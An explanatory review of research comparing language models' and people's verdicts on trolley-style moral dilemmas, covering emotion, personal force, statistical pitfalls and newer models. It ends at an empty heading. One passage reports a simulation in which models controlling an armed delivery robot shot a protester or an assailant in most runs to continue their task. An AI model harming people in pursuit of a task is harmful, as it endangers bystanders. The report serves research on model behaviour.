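# How language models judge emotionally vivid moral dilemmas

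## Human emotion and moral dilemmas, and how language models are tested on them

A sacrificial dilemma is a short story in which someone can save several people by causing the death of another. Philosophers invented these stories to test moral theories. Psychologists adopted them because people's verdicts depend on how the death comes about and, it seems, on how the reader feels about it, as well as on the number of lives at stake. More recently, researchers have given the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. These models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, but they have no bodies, and it isn't obvious whether their verdicts should change when people's do.

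Most of this work goes back to two cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of doing so. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path. Far fewer people approve of this. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, gives the usual approval rates as about four-fifths for the switch and half for the push. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied considerably.

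One person dies and five live in both cases, yet people judge them differently. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs up more feeling than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this feeling affects people's judgments. Another explanation is that pushing uses the stranger as a means. But Greene and colleagues pointed out that most people still approve of hitting the switch when the side track loops back towards the five and only the body of the one person stops the trolley, which also uses that person as a means.

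To test this in a brain scanner, they needed many stories of each sort and a rule for sorting them. A dilemma counts as personal if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm, the harm falls on a particular person or group, and the harm does not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. All other moral dilemmas count as impersonal. The footbridge case meets all three conditions, and the switch case fails the last. The personal–impersonal gap is how much more readily people endorse the proposed action in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. The rule was rough enough that the impersonal set included both the switch case and a story about keeping the money from a lost wallet, so a gap averaged over the whole set partly reflects other differences between the stories.

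Greene's group built a dual-process account on this distinction, in which a case like the footbridge sets off a quick, automatic aversion to the act, while a slower, more effortful process weighs the outcomes. When the two conflict, people usually follow the aversion. Psychologists call a verdict for killing one to save five "utilitarian", after the theory that judges acts by their consequences, and a verdict against it "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. In a later imaging study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2004) found that difficult personal dilemmas engaged brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control.

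Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist account, also from 2001, gives reasoning a smaller role. Haidt holds that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, largely to persuade others. Greene, discussing Haidt in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, describes an old experiment in which people chose among identical items on a display. They tended to take the item on the right, then justified the choice by features that could not have guided it. If Haidt is right, the reasons people give are poor evidence of what moved them. Much the same caution applies when a model gives a verdict and then a reason, since it has already produced the verdict before it starts writing the reason.

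### What the human experiments found

The 2001 imaging study was small, with nine undergraduates in each of two experiments. Each participant judged 60 dilemmas in the scanner. Three regions that earlier work had linked to emotion (the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus) were more active during personal dilemmas than during impersonal or non-moral ones. Regions linked to working memory were less active. To check whether emotional vocabulary alone could explain the result, Greene and colleagues had five participants name the colours of emotional words, some of them taken from the dilemmas. The words alone did not significantly activate the emotion-related regions. This check was preliminary, but it is relevant to tests of language models, which have only the words of a dilemma to work from.

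The same study included a reaction-time result that for some years looked like the best behavioural evidence for the theory. People took longer to approve of a personal harm than to condemn it, as if they first had to override a feeling. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, found that a small number of the stories accounted for the effect. Greene (2009) accepted this in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*. Several of the supposed dilemmas described a personal harm with no good reason for it, and participants condemned these quickly, which lowered the average time for "no". The difference disappeared in the dilemmas that involved a real conflict.

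Greene kept the theory and argued that it had never depended on the sorting rule. The footbridge case might provoke an aversion because the harm is personal in the 2001 sense, because it is intentional, or for some other reason. He also pointed to a newer experiment in which people judged dilemmas under extra mental load. The load slowed their utilitarian verdicts but not their deontological ones, as expected if only the utilitarian verdicts need effort. Still, the episode shows that giving a model 60 stories and reporting only one average can be misleading.

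Stronger evidence came from people with brain damage. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, helps generate social emotions such as compassion and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage there, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people on 50 scenarios. Ten other people rated how emotional the proposed actions were on a scale from 1 to 7, with personal actions averaging 5.9 and impersonal ones 3.0. The three groups did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas, but on personal dilemmas the odds that the six patients with ventromedial damage would endorse the action were 2.81 times those of the healthy group and 3.30 times those of the other patients.

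The difference came entirely from 13 "high-conflict" stories, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, where the odds ratios rose to 4.70 and 5.38. In the other eight personal stories, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients said no, so they had not simply become indifferent to harm. Greene later described the result as about five times more utilitarian judgments, which overstates it, because odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If healthy people approved 40 per cent of the time, odds 4.7 times as high would mean approval about 76 per cent of the time, which is less than twice as often. The result also comes from only six patients, and the corrected p-value for the high-conflict comparison with the healthy group was exactly 0.05.

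*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested what makes an act feel personal by comparing four versions of the footbridge dilemma. The agent pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, or drops him through a trapdoor using a switch that is either near the victim or far away. People recruited in public places in New York and Boston each rated one version on a nine-point scale. Neither touching the victim nor standing near him made a significant difference. Ratings did depend on "personal force", meaning that the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim. The difference between the pole and the nearby switch was modest, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers).

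A further experiment with 366 people added intention as a factor. The agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch in time, and a man is in his way. In one version the agent knocks the man off by running into him, and in another he deliberately pushes him aside. The man falls to his death either way. People judged the push more harshly than the collision, which they judged about as leniently as cases with no bodily force. Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the work in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster. They could not settle whether this effect depends on intention in all cultures, because the evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive.

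Whether emotion causes these verdicts is disputed. The results from ventromedial patients suggest that it does, as does a finding cited in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* that healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma are less inclined to endorse the harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with hippocampal damage showed more arousal and approved of fewer sacrifices. But ventromedial patients also reject unfair offers of money unusually often, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple account based on altered emotional responses can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) had already proposed that unfair offers provoke frustration, which these patients control badly. Quinlan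 and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object more fundamentally that researchers infer the mental process from the answer. If half the participants approve of a sacrifice, that could mean that half of them reasoned about consequences, that all of them did but often made mistakes, or that they answered at random. Brain activity doesn't settle which process they used, because the regions involved have many functions. The gap in people's verdicts is much better established than any explanation of it, so a model that shows the same gap has not thereby shown anything like an emotion.

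### Four ways to bring emotion into a dilemma

Experimenters can vary at least four different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- How the harm is done: the agent pushes a man instead of hitting a switch. This changes the act itself, so a change of verdict need not come from feeling. A plain rule against laying hands on people would have the same effect.
- How vividly the story describes the suffering. The same people die, but the reader learns what it was like, or learns a victim's name.
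- What a character in the story feels. A narrator may report dread before the act or guilt after it. Readers can share the feeling, but they can also treat it as evidence, since guilt suggests that the narrator did something wrong.
- What state the judge is in. With people, the experimenter induces a mood before they read the case. With models, the nearest equivalents are a prompt to answer as an angry or frightened person would, and activation steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity.

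Psychologists call emotion about the case at hand, such as horror at the thought of the push, integral. They call emotion from elsewhere, such as a good mood left over from a film, incidental. Hardly anyone would defend a verdict that depended on such a mood, but integral emotion is harder to dismiss because it may draw attention to something that matters.

Vivid description and a character's reported feelings are both forms of emotional framing, which is wording that adds feeling to a case while the experimenter tries to keep the action and its outcome the same. But such wording can also add facts. For example, saying that a victim screamed for an hour adds feeling, but it also adds an hour of pain that the neutral version didn't mention. If the verdict then changes, the judge may be responding to the new fact rather than the emotion.

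### Putting a dilemma to a model

The experimenter sends the dilemma as text, followed by a question and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers, so researchers ask it many times. For example, in *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) put each of 60 scenarios to a model 30 times, asking for a yes or no and a reason. Thirty answers still leave a wide margin of error, about 18 percentage points either way at the 95 per cent level if half the answers are yes.

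How much a model's answers vary depends on a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. A model that says yes 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 would say yes 64 per cent of the time at 0.7, about 88 per cent at 0.2, and always at zero. Garcia and colleagues chose 0.7 so that the answers would vary about as much as people's do.

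Thirty calls to a model only loosely resemble thirty human participants, though. The participants have different upbringings, while the calls sample the same model repeatedly, with an amount of noise the experimenter chose. This especially affects Cohen's d, because lowering the temperature shrinks the spread of the answers and can make d enormous without changing the model's leanings at all. Differences in percentage points are safer to compare with human ones, although temperature affects them too.

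The form of the answer matters as well. A forced choice is easy to count, but at temperature zero it hides any shift too small to change the answer from no to yes. A rating, typically from 1 to 7, can pick up smaller shifts. Ratings from different experiments are not interchangeable, however, because a scale that runs from "forbidden" through "permissible" to "obligatory" measures something slightly different from one that runs from less to more acceptable. Yes–no questions can also be distorted by a yes–no bias, which is a tendency to give one of the two answers whichever action it stands for. In the task that Koenigs and colleagues used, "yes" always meant doing the harm, so a model biased towards "no" would appear averse to killing. Also asking the question in a form where "yes" means not doing the harm reveals this bias.

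A model may decline to judge a dilemma, or set out both sides without choosing. Garcia and colleagues removed such ambiguous answers from their two collections of 3,600 human and model responses each, which left 3,542 in one and 3,420 in the other. That loss was small, but with a more cautious model it could be large, and it could fall mostly on the gruesome cases. Suppose a model is asked about each of two dilemmas 100 times. On the switch dilemma it says yes 40 times and no 60 times. On the footbridge dilemma it says yes 20 times, says no 30 times and refuses 50 times. Dropping the refusals gives 40 per cent approval for both dilemmas, while counting them as failures to endorse gives a gap of 20 points. Neither method is wrong, but readers need to know the refusal rate for each kind of dilemma.

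The version of the model also matters. A base model only continues text, so the experimenter has to write the dilemma as a passage that stops where the verdict should come, and can then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Instruction tuning is further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests, and developers also use it to shape what the assistant will say about killing. If a base model and its tuned version answer the same dilemmas differently, the later training caused the difference, but if they agree, the pattern probably comes from the text that the base model learned from. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, which can affect the verdict, unlike a justification added afterwards.

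The switch and footbridge cases appear in many books, articles and web pages, often with a remark on what most people say. A model can give the usual human answers because they were in its training data, and no setting removes this problem. New stories with the same structure are a better test than the famous ones.

### Three possible results

An experiment of this kind can have three results. The model's verdicts may shift in the same direction as people's and by about the same amount. They may differ from the human pattern in a consistent way, with a larger shift, no shift or a reversed one. Or they may change with the wording but in no consistent direction. To tell these results apart, the experimenter needs several rewordings of each case that keep the facts the same, and preferably human answers to the same texts. The invented figures below show the personal–impersonal gap, in percentage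 points, for four such rewordings.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 28 | 33 | 29 |
| Reproduction | 27 | 34 | 25 | 31 |
| Divergence, exaggerated | 85 | 90 | 88 | 84 |
| Divergence, no gap | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Divergence, reversed | −25 | −31 | −22 | −28 |
| Unpredictable shift | 45 | −30 | 10 | −20 |

The model in the bottom row has an average gap of about one point, nearly the same as the model with no gap, but its verdicts swing by as much as 75 points between wordings, while the other model's are steady. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that how the harm is done affects neither model's verdicts. A researcher would have reported an exaggerated human pattern after trying only wording A, or a reversed one after trying only wording B.

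The same comparison works for emotional framing, using the difference between the emotional and neutral versions of a story instead of the gap. The neutral version has to leave room for the model's approval to change. If a model condemns the sacrifice every time in both versions, it will show no shift, which could mean either that added emotion has no effect on it or that its approval was already as low as it could go.

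## Sixty classic dilemmas given to GPT-3.5 models and to people

Garcia and colleagues tested whether language models show the personal–impersonal gap by giving them the 60 stories that Greene's group used to measure the gap in people in the 2004 imaging study. Thirty people, most of them in Britain, also answered the stories. The two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, belong to the GPT-3.5 family and date from 2022. They were several generations out of date when the article appeared in August 2026, so the result is very weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. It is still worth examining because its most striking number is easy to misread, and results from newer models could be misread in the same way.

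The set contains personal dilemmas, impersonal dilemmas, and non-moral stories about ordinary choices, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait for a promotion. Each story ends with a question about whether some action is appropriate. Each person answered every story once, and each model answered each one 30 times.

### The gap in people and in the two models

People and models alike endorsed the proposed action least often in the personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues chart the endorsement rates without giving percentages, but they report Cohen's d for the gap between impersonal and personal dilemmas. It was 0.69 in people, 2.23 in text-davinci-002 and 12.11 in text-davinci-003. They describe the last figure as an even greater sensitivity to the way the harm is done. Cohen's d depends on the spread of the answers as much as on the gap, so a value about eighteen times as large as people's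 doesn't mean that the model's aversion to personal harm was eighteen times as strong.

In an example with invented numbers, people and a model rate how acceptable some acts are on a scale from 1 to 7, and both rate the impersonal acts 0.4 points higher on average than the personal ones. The people disagree a fair amount, so their ratings have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.6, which gives a d of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. The model gives almost the same rating every time, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so its d is 0.4 ÷ 0.03, or 13.3, which is twenty times the people's d even though the 0.4-point gap is the same.

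The actual study used yes–no answers, so the gap in approval couldn't exceed 100 percentage points. If text-davinci-003's gap were eighteen times as large as people's, people's gap could be at most about 6 points, but on the switch and footbridge pair it is usually 30 points or more. The model's answers also varied little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap can be at most 1, so a d of 12.11 means the spread was at most about 0.08.

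Part of that small spread probably comes from averaging. The degrees of freedom in the tests (29 for each model) indicate that Garcia and colleagues treated each of the 30 runs as a participant and averaged its answers over all the stories of one kind. Suppose another invented model answers 20 stories of each kind, saying yes to any impersonal story with probability 0.7 and to any personal story with probability 0.3. Its single answers are quite unpredictable, but the average of 20 independent answers has a spread of only about 0.10 (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), so d is about 3.9. People's averages will spread more than this if some people tend to say yes across the stories and others tend to say no. A model's runs don't differ in this way when each story is sent in a separate call.

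In an earlier experiment on text-davinci-003, reported in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran the switch and footbridge cases 1,030 times at a temperature of 1. The model called the switch permissible in 36 per cent of runs and the push in none, a gap of 36 percentage points. In the large human replication project whose materials they used, 17 per cent of people called the push permissible. The human d of 1.35 in that project implies, on the usual conversion from odds, that about 70 per cent approved of the switch, so people's gap was over 50 points. The model had the smaller gap on this pair, but it approved of the switch so seldom that its approval could not have fallen by more than 36 points.

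Park and colleagues couldn't compute their planned statistic for the trolley cases because the model's answers about the push didn't vary at all. The effects they could compute were sometimes very large, including one on a question unrelated to harm. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. This effect had a d of 0.78 in the human replication and 9.25 in text-davinci-003. A very large d from this model is therefore not evidence that it objects especially strongly to pushing someone off a bridge. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, treat this as a general problem in comparing models with people, because many studies have found that models' answers vary less.

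### What thirty runs can stand for

Repeated answers from one model estimate how likely that model is to say yes to a particular story, given its wording and the temperature setting. Asking 3,000 times instead of 30 would cut the margin of error to a tenth and make the statistical evidence for a gap look stronger. That evidence was already extreme for text-davinci-003. The Bayes factor, which expresses how much better the data fit a gap than no gap, was about 10²⁶ for the model and about 5 for the people. But more runs wouldn't show how a different model would answer, or how the same model would answer a reworded story.

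Variation between a model's runs also can't represent disagreement among people. Suppose half of a group always approves of diverting the trolley and the other half never does, while a model approves in half of its runs. The averages match, but each person would probably give the same answer next week, while the model's next answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The model's variation therefore wouldn't show a researcher who approves of the sacrifice or why people differ over it.

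Telling the model to answer as different people did little to vary its answers. Park and colleagues repeated the footbridge question with randomly assembled descriptions, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. The model still called the push impermissible in all 982 runs.

Newer models' answers also vary too little. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged a doctor who either reports fraudulent billing or keeps quiet. Each model answered as 200 simulated people in each condition, but the simulated person's age or student status barely changed the ratings. In each of two conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the doctor's sense of duty the same rating every time. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports similarly uniform answers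 to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, though people's opinions on them ranged widely.

Wu and Dreher avoid the problem with d by giving differences in scale points. Reporting the fraud, by any channel, raised people's ratings of the doctor's character by 1.23 points on a six-point scale. The five models' ratings rose by between 0.62 and 2.61 points. Some models therefore exaggerated the human effect, but by a factor of about two at most, and one model's effect was half the human size. Percentages for Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas would have allowed the same comparison.

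### A human result that changed between versions

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri posted an earlier version of the work, *The Moral Turing Test*, as a preprint on 9 October 2024. It reported no significant difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas in the human sample. The published article reports a significant difference, with a t-value of 2.8, and presents it as a replication of the classic finding. It doesn't mention the earlier result or explain the change.

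A new group of participants is an unlikely explanation, because the article says data collection ended on 25 May 2024, more than four months before the preprint appeared. It seems more likely that Garcia and colleagues changed the test or how they cleaned the data, but that is a guess. The article also lists 30 people, yet the human test has 30 degrees of freedom, which would mean 31 people if the test compares each person's two averages. Garcia and colleagues did not preregister any of the experiments, so there is no earlier plan to check the analysis against.

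This casts little doubt on the gap in people generally, which rests on far larger samples, but it does make 0.69 an imprecise baseline. Its 95 per cent interval, calculated from the t-value, runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.2, so even as a ratio of two d values, "eighteen times" could be anything from about ten to about sixty.

### Whether the models were more utilitarian

Garcia and colleagues found that neither model was more utilitarian than the human participants, and that text-davinci-003 was less utilitarian in the personal dilemmas. They found no sign that the models added up the lives and acted on the total, which many people expect of a machine. Park and colleagues' results for the switch and the push are consistent with this.

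"Utilitarian" here means only that the answer was yes, however, and not every story involves a trade-off between lives. In one, a driver decides whether to leave an injured man by the roadside to protect the car's leather upholstery. The model answered that a life matters more than the seats, and a utilitarian would agree. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the responses as utilitarian or deontological. Analyzing only the high-conflict stories, as Koenigs's group did with brain-damaged patients, would have tested the claim better.

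The ambiguous replies that Garcia and colleagues discarded may also matter. There were 58 in the collection with text-davinci-002 and 180 in the one with text-davinci-003. If both collections used the same human answers, as the single group of 30 people suggests, at least 122 of the 180 came from text-davinci-003, or about 7 per cent of its answers. The article doesn't break them down by kind of story. If most of them came from personal dilemmas, the model was less uniformly opposed to personal harm than the remaining answers suggest.

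Garcia and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-003 was so uniform because developers train newer models to give socially accepted answers, which makes the answers less diverse. They borrow the idea of a "correct answer" effect from Park and colleagues, who use the term when at least 99 per cent of runs give the same reply to a question that has no agreed answer. The suggestion is plausible, but testing it would require a base model, and neither model in the study is one. A yes–no bias could also have contributed.

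Answers that barely vary between runs can still depend on the order of the options. When Park and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about its politics, it answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6 per cent of runs. After they reversed the options, it answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3 per cent. Order mattered less for the footbridge dilemma, where it answered "impermissible" in more than 99 per cent of runs either way.

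### Readers preferred the newer model's answers to personal dilemmas

Garcia and colleagues collected these answers mainly as material for a second experiment. They recruited 230 new participants, who each read about 45 answers, roughly half of them from a model. For each answer, participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, then said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason. They identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time when the model was text-davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was text-davinci-003.

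Readers agreed more with the human answers on non-moral stories, but on personal dilemmas they preferred text-davinci-003's answers (d = 0.67). This d reflects the spread among human readers, so it doesn't have the problem described above. The preference for text-davinci-002 was smaller and not significant (d = 0.31). Yet across both collections, readers agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. They also took words such as "lives" and "save" as signs of AI writing, although the models' answers were no more in favor of sacrificing people than the human answers were.

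Readers could have preferred the model's answers for their verdicts alone, even if its reasons were no better, because the agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of readers oppose a sacrifice, as do 60 per cent of the human answers and 95 per cent of the model's. Because the model gives the majority's verdict more often, a reader will agree with its verdict 68 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a human answer.

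Garcia and colleagues also tried to find out whether polished writing contributed to readers' preference for the AI's answers. They had a GPT-3.5 model shorten text-davinci-002's answers and add typing errors, and readers of this version showed no significant preference for the AI's answers to personal dilemmas (d = 0.10). The researchers take this as a probable sign that the quality of the writing matters. But readers had not significantly preferred text-davinci-002's original answers either, so altering text-davinci-003's answers would have been a more useful test.

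### Whether the models had already met the dilemmas

Researchers have reused Greene's 60 stories for two decades, so the davinci models' training data probably included more of them than the two famous trolley cases. People outside OpenAI can't search that data directly, because developers of large commercial models seldom release it. Garcia and colleagues don't discuss this possible overlap, and studies like theirs usually don't. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of those studies compared the models' predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions.

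A model that had learned the published findings on these dilemmas could exaggerate the human pattern by repeating the majority verdict. Most people refuse to push the man, and a model that gave this answer every time would turn a majority into unanimity, widening the gap and shrinking the spread. That would fit text-davinci-003's answers to the footbridge case, but it fits the switch case badly. The same literature reports that most people approve of diverting the trolley, yet the model rejected it 64 per cent of the time in Park and colleagues' runs, which simple copying can't explain. A general tendency to avoid endorsing killing, perhaps from later training, explains both answers better, although familiarity with the footbridge story may have added to the effect.

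Other moral stories provide more direct evidence that models can rely on familiar wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from published studies and altered a few words, or even a single letter, to change the meaning. In one, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, people's average rating of this act rose from −2.94 to 0.48. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 items, the correlation between people's ratings and those of four models was 0.97 to 0.99 for the original wording and 0.46 to 0.64 for the new wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the davinci models, had the largest drop, from 0.97 to 0.46.

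Memorisation could explain this result, but so could other factors. Some of the new items are bizarre (in one, a lift door closes on an elderly mosquito), and a model may treat the odd word as a mistake, even though the instructions said that strange wording was not an error. People's ratings of the new items were also closer together, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. Schröder and colleagues did not use Greene's dilemmas, so their experiment can't show how much the davinci models' results depended on those dilemmas being in their training data.

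## Pushing and switching in newer models, alone and in groups

Models released since the GPT-3.5 family mostly give the usual human answers to the switch and footbridge cases. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) put both cases to eight models from eight companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven chose to divert the trolley. Six refused to push the stranger off the bridge, and only Gemini agreed to. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case.

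The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. GPT-5 defended pulling the lever as minimising total harm, but rejected the push as direct, intentional killing. Claude objected to using a person as an instrument, and Grok 4 called the push equivalent to murder. Gemini argued that the numbers were the same in both cases, but acknowledged that it could not reproduce the emotional weight people attach to the act.

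Neuman and colleagues first asked each model to analyse the dilemma, and pressed it for a choice only if it hadn't made one. The models recognised the trolley problem and connected it to the standard moral theories. A model that has just summarised the textbook debate may go on to give the textbook's verdict.

The results also depend on how researchers count refusals. *CORDA* (2026), a set of moral tests for models, treats any refusal as a choice to do nothing. Under that rule, Mistral would join the six models that wouldn't push, but it would be the only one of the eight to let five people die in the switch case.

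### How firm the refusals are

Neuman's group reports one choice per model for each case, so we can't tell how often a model would repeat its answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports repeated answers for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o answered no to pushing 97 to 100 per cent of the time under all four versions of the prompt. When the prompt described the story in full, it gave the utilitarian answer to the switch case every time. The gap between its rates of utilitarian answers in the two cases was therefore at least 97 percentage points, while people's is usually between 30 and a little over 50. This comparison shows GPT-4o exaggerating the human pattern, and it uses percentages, so it doesn't depend on Cohen's d.

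OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, were much less uniform. When the prompt described the footbridge story, they gave the utilitarian answer 43 to 71 per cent of the time, so a model that refused to push on one run could easily agree to on another. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. When the order of the two options was reversed, the share of o3's replies with no usable answer fell from 55 to 28 per cent, and its refusals to push rose to 66 per cent.

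Models from different companies also disagree about the push. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models with and without extended reasoning. On the footbridge case, the models gave different verdicts and cited different moral theories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among those that rejected the push, with a stated confidence of 4 out of 5.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence about direct harm by the newest models. Five models controlled an armed delivery robot in a simulation. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

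These scenes have no switch version, so they don't measure the personal–impersonal gap. They do suggest that a model's verdict on a famous philosophical case, such as a refusal to push, may predict little about what it does when it has a job to finish. GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company as GPT-5.6, refused to kill one stranger to save five, whereas shooting the protester saved nobody. However, the models and the tasks differ too much for a proper comparison.

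### The same stories given to people

Neuman's group had no human participants, but *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet twelve scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In a trolley story with three options, 27 per cent of people would push a stranger, 34 per cent would use the switch and 39 per cent would do nothing. Both models chose the switch. When the only options were to push or do nothing, both models refused to push, while 41 per cent of the 610 people who answered that version said they would (37 per cent in Persian, 35 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Arabic).

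Each model answered each question once, through the ordinary chat website, so "100 per cent" in the article's tables represents a single reply. Barabadi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT 5 agreed with ChatGPT 4 on 82 per cent of the choices, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Sonnet 3.5 on 71 per cent. Some of the disagreement between versions may be ordinary variation between runs.

Two hospital scenarios are more informative than the trolley problem because they are less famous and because people and models rated a direct and an indirect way of causing a death on the same scale, from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In the ventilator story, a hospital director can save five patients by taking a young man off his ventilator or by sharing its supply among them, which lowers his oxygen until he dies. In the intensive care story, the director can use a comatose patient's organs to save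 five people, or give the beds to five injured patients and leave an elderly woman to die. The human averages below are calculated from the published rating distributions.

| | Direct | Indirect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator: people, in Persian | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Ventilator: people, in English | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Ventilator: ChatGPT | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ventilator: Claude Sonnet | 4 | 5 | 1 |
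| Intensive care: people, in Persian | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Intensive care: people, in English | 4.3 | 3.9 | −0.4 |
| Intensive care: ChatGPT | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intensive care: Claude Sonnet | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In the ventilator story, the models' preference for indirect harm was no larger than people's, and Sonnet's was smaller. In the intensive care story, the models' preference was far larger than people's. A general aversion to direct harm would not obviously explain this difference, since both stories involve killing a particular patient. The models may have applied the firm and much-discussed rule in medical ethics against taking organs from living patients without consent. But with one rating per model, a difference of a point or two could be noise.

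Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 14 models and 27 trolley scenarios, many of them absurd. Every question was about whether to pull a lever, so the experiment doesn't test pushing. Without any added moral instruction, every model pulled the lever in the standard case, and 73 per cent of some 15 million votes on a public website also favoured pulling it. Low approval of switching therefore doesn't limit the gap between switching and pushing for these models, whereas it did for text-davinci-003.

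Ding and colleagues also told the models to follow one of nine outlooks. Across all 27 scenarios, the models pulled the lever 66 per cent of the time with no outlook specified, 82 per cent when told to be utilitarian and 44 per cent when told to put safety first. So a short general instruction can make a model much less likely to intervene, even when the story and its vividness stay the same. A developer's safety training could plausibly have a similar effect. The researchers also found that the models' explanations didn't support their answers in 8 per cent of cases with no outlook specified, and in 14 per cent when the models were told to follow deontology. This is another reason to treat the models' stated objections to pushing with caution.

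### Whether force itself makes the difference

Pushing the stranger involves personal force and also uses the stranger's death as a means, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect. The models' objections to killing intentionally or to using someone as an instrument don't depend on physical contact.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, tried to estimate the two effects separately. They collected 62 moral stories from four earlier papers, and experts labelled each story for five features, including whether the agent used personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. The researchers estimated each feature's effect by subtracting the average approval of stories without it from the average approval of stories with it.

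People approved less when the agent used personal force. Of the models available in 2023, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 did too. No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, although people did. Text-davinci-003 didn't match people on personal force, which is surprising given how strongly it separated Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas. Perhaps it was responding to something else in those stories, since Greene's original sorting rule doesn't require personal force.

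Both results are less certain because the 62 stories differ in plot as well as in the labelled features. If the stories with personal force also involved more deaths that the agent could have avoided, the subtraction would count the effect of avoidable death as an effect of force. In the 2009 footbridge experiment, Greene's group avoided this problem by keeping the rest of the story the same. The results from Nie and colleagues are therefore only weak evidence that some models respond to force itself, and those models are now more than three years old.

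### What happens when models discuss the dilemma

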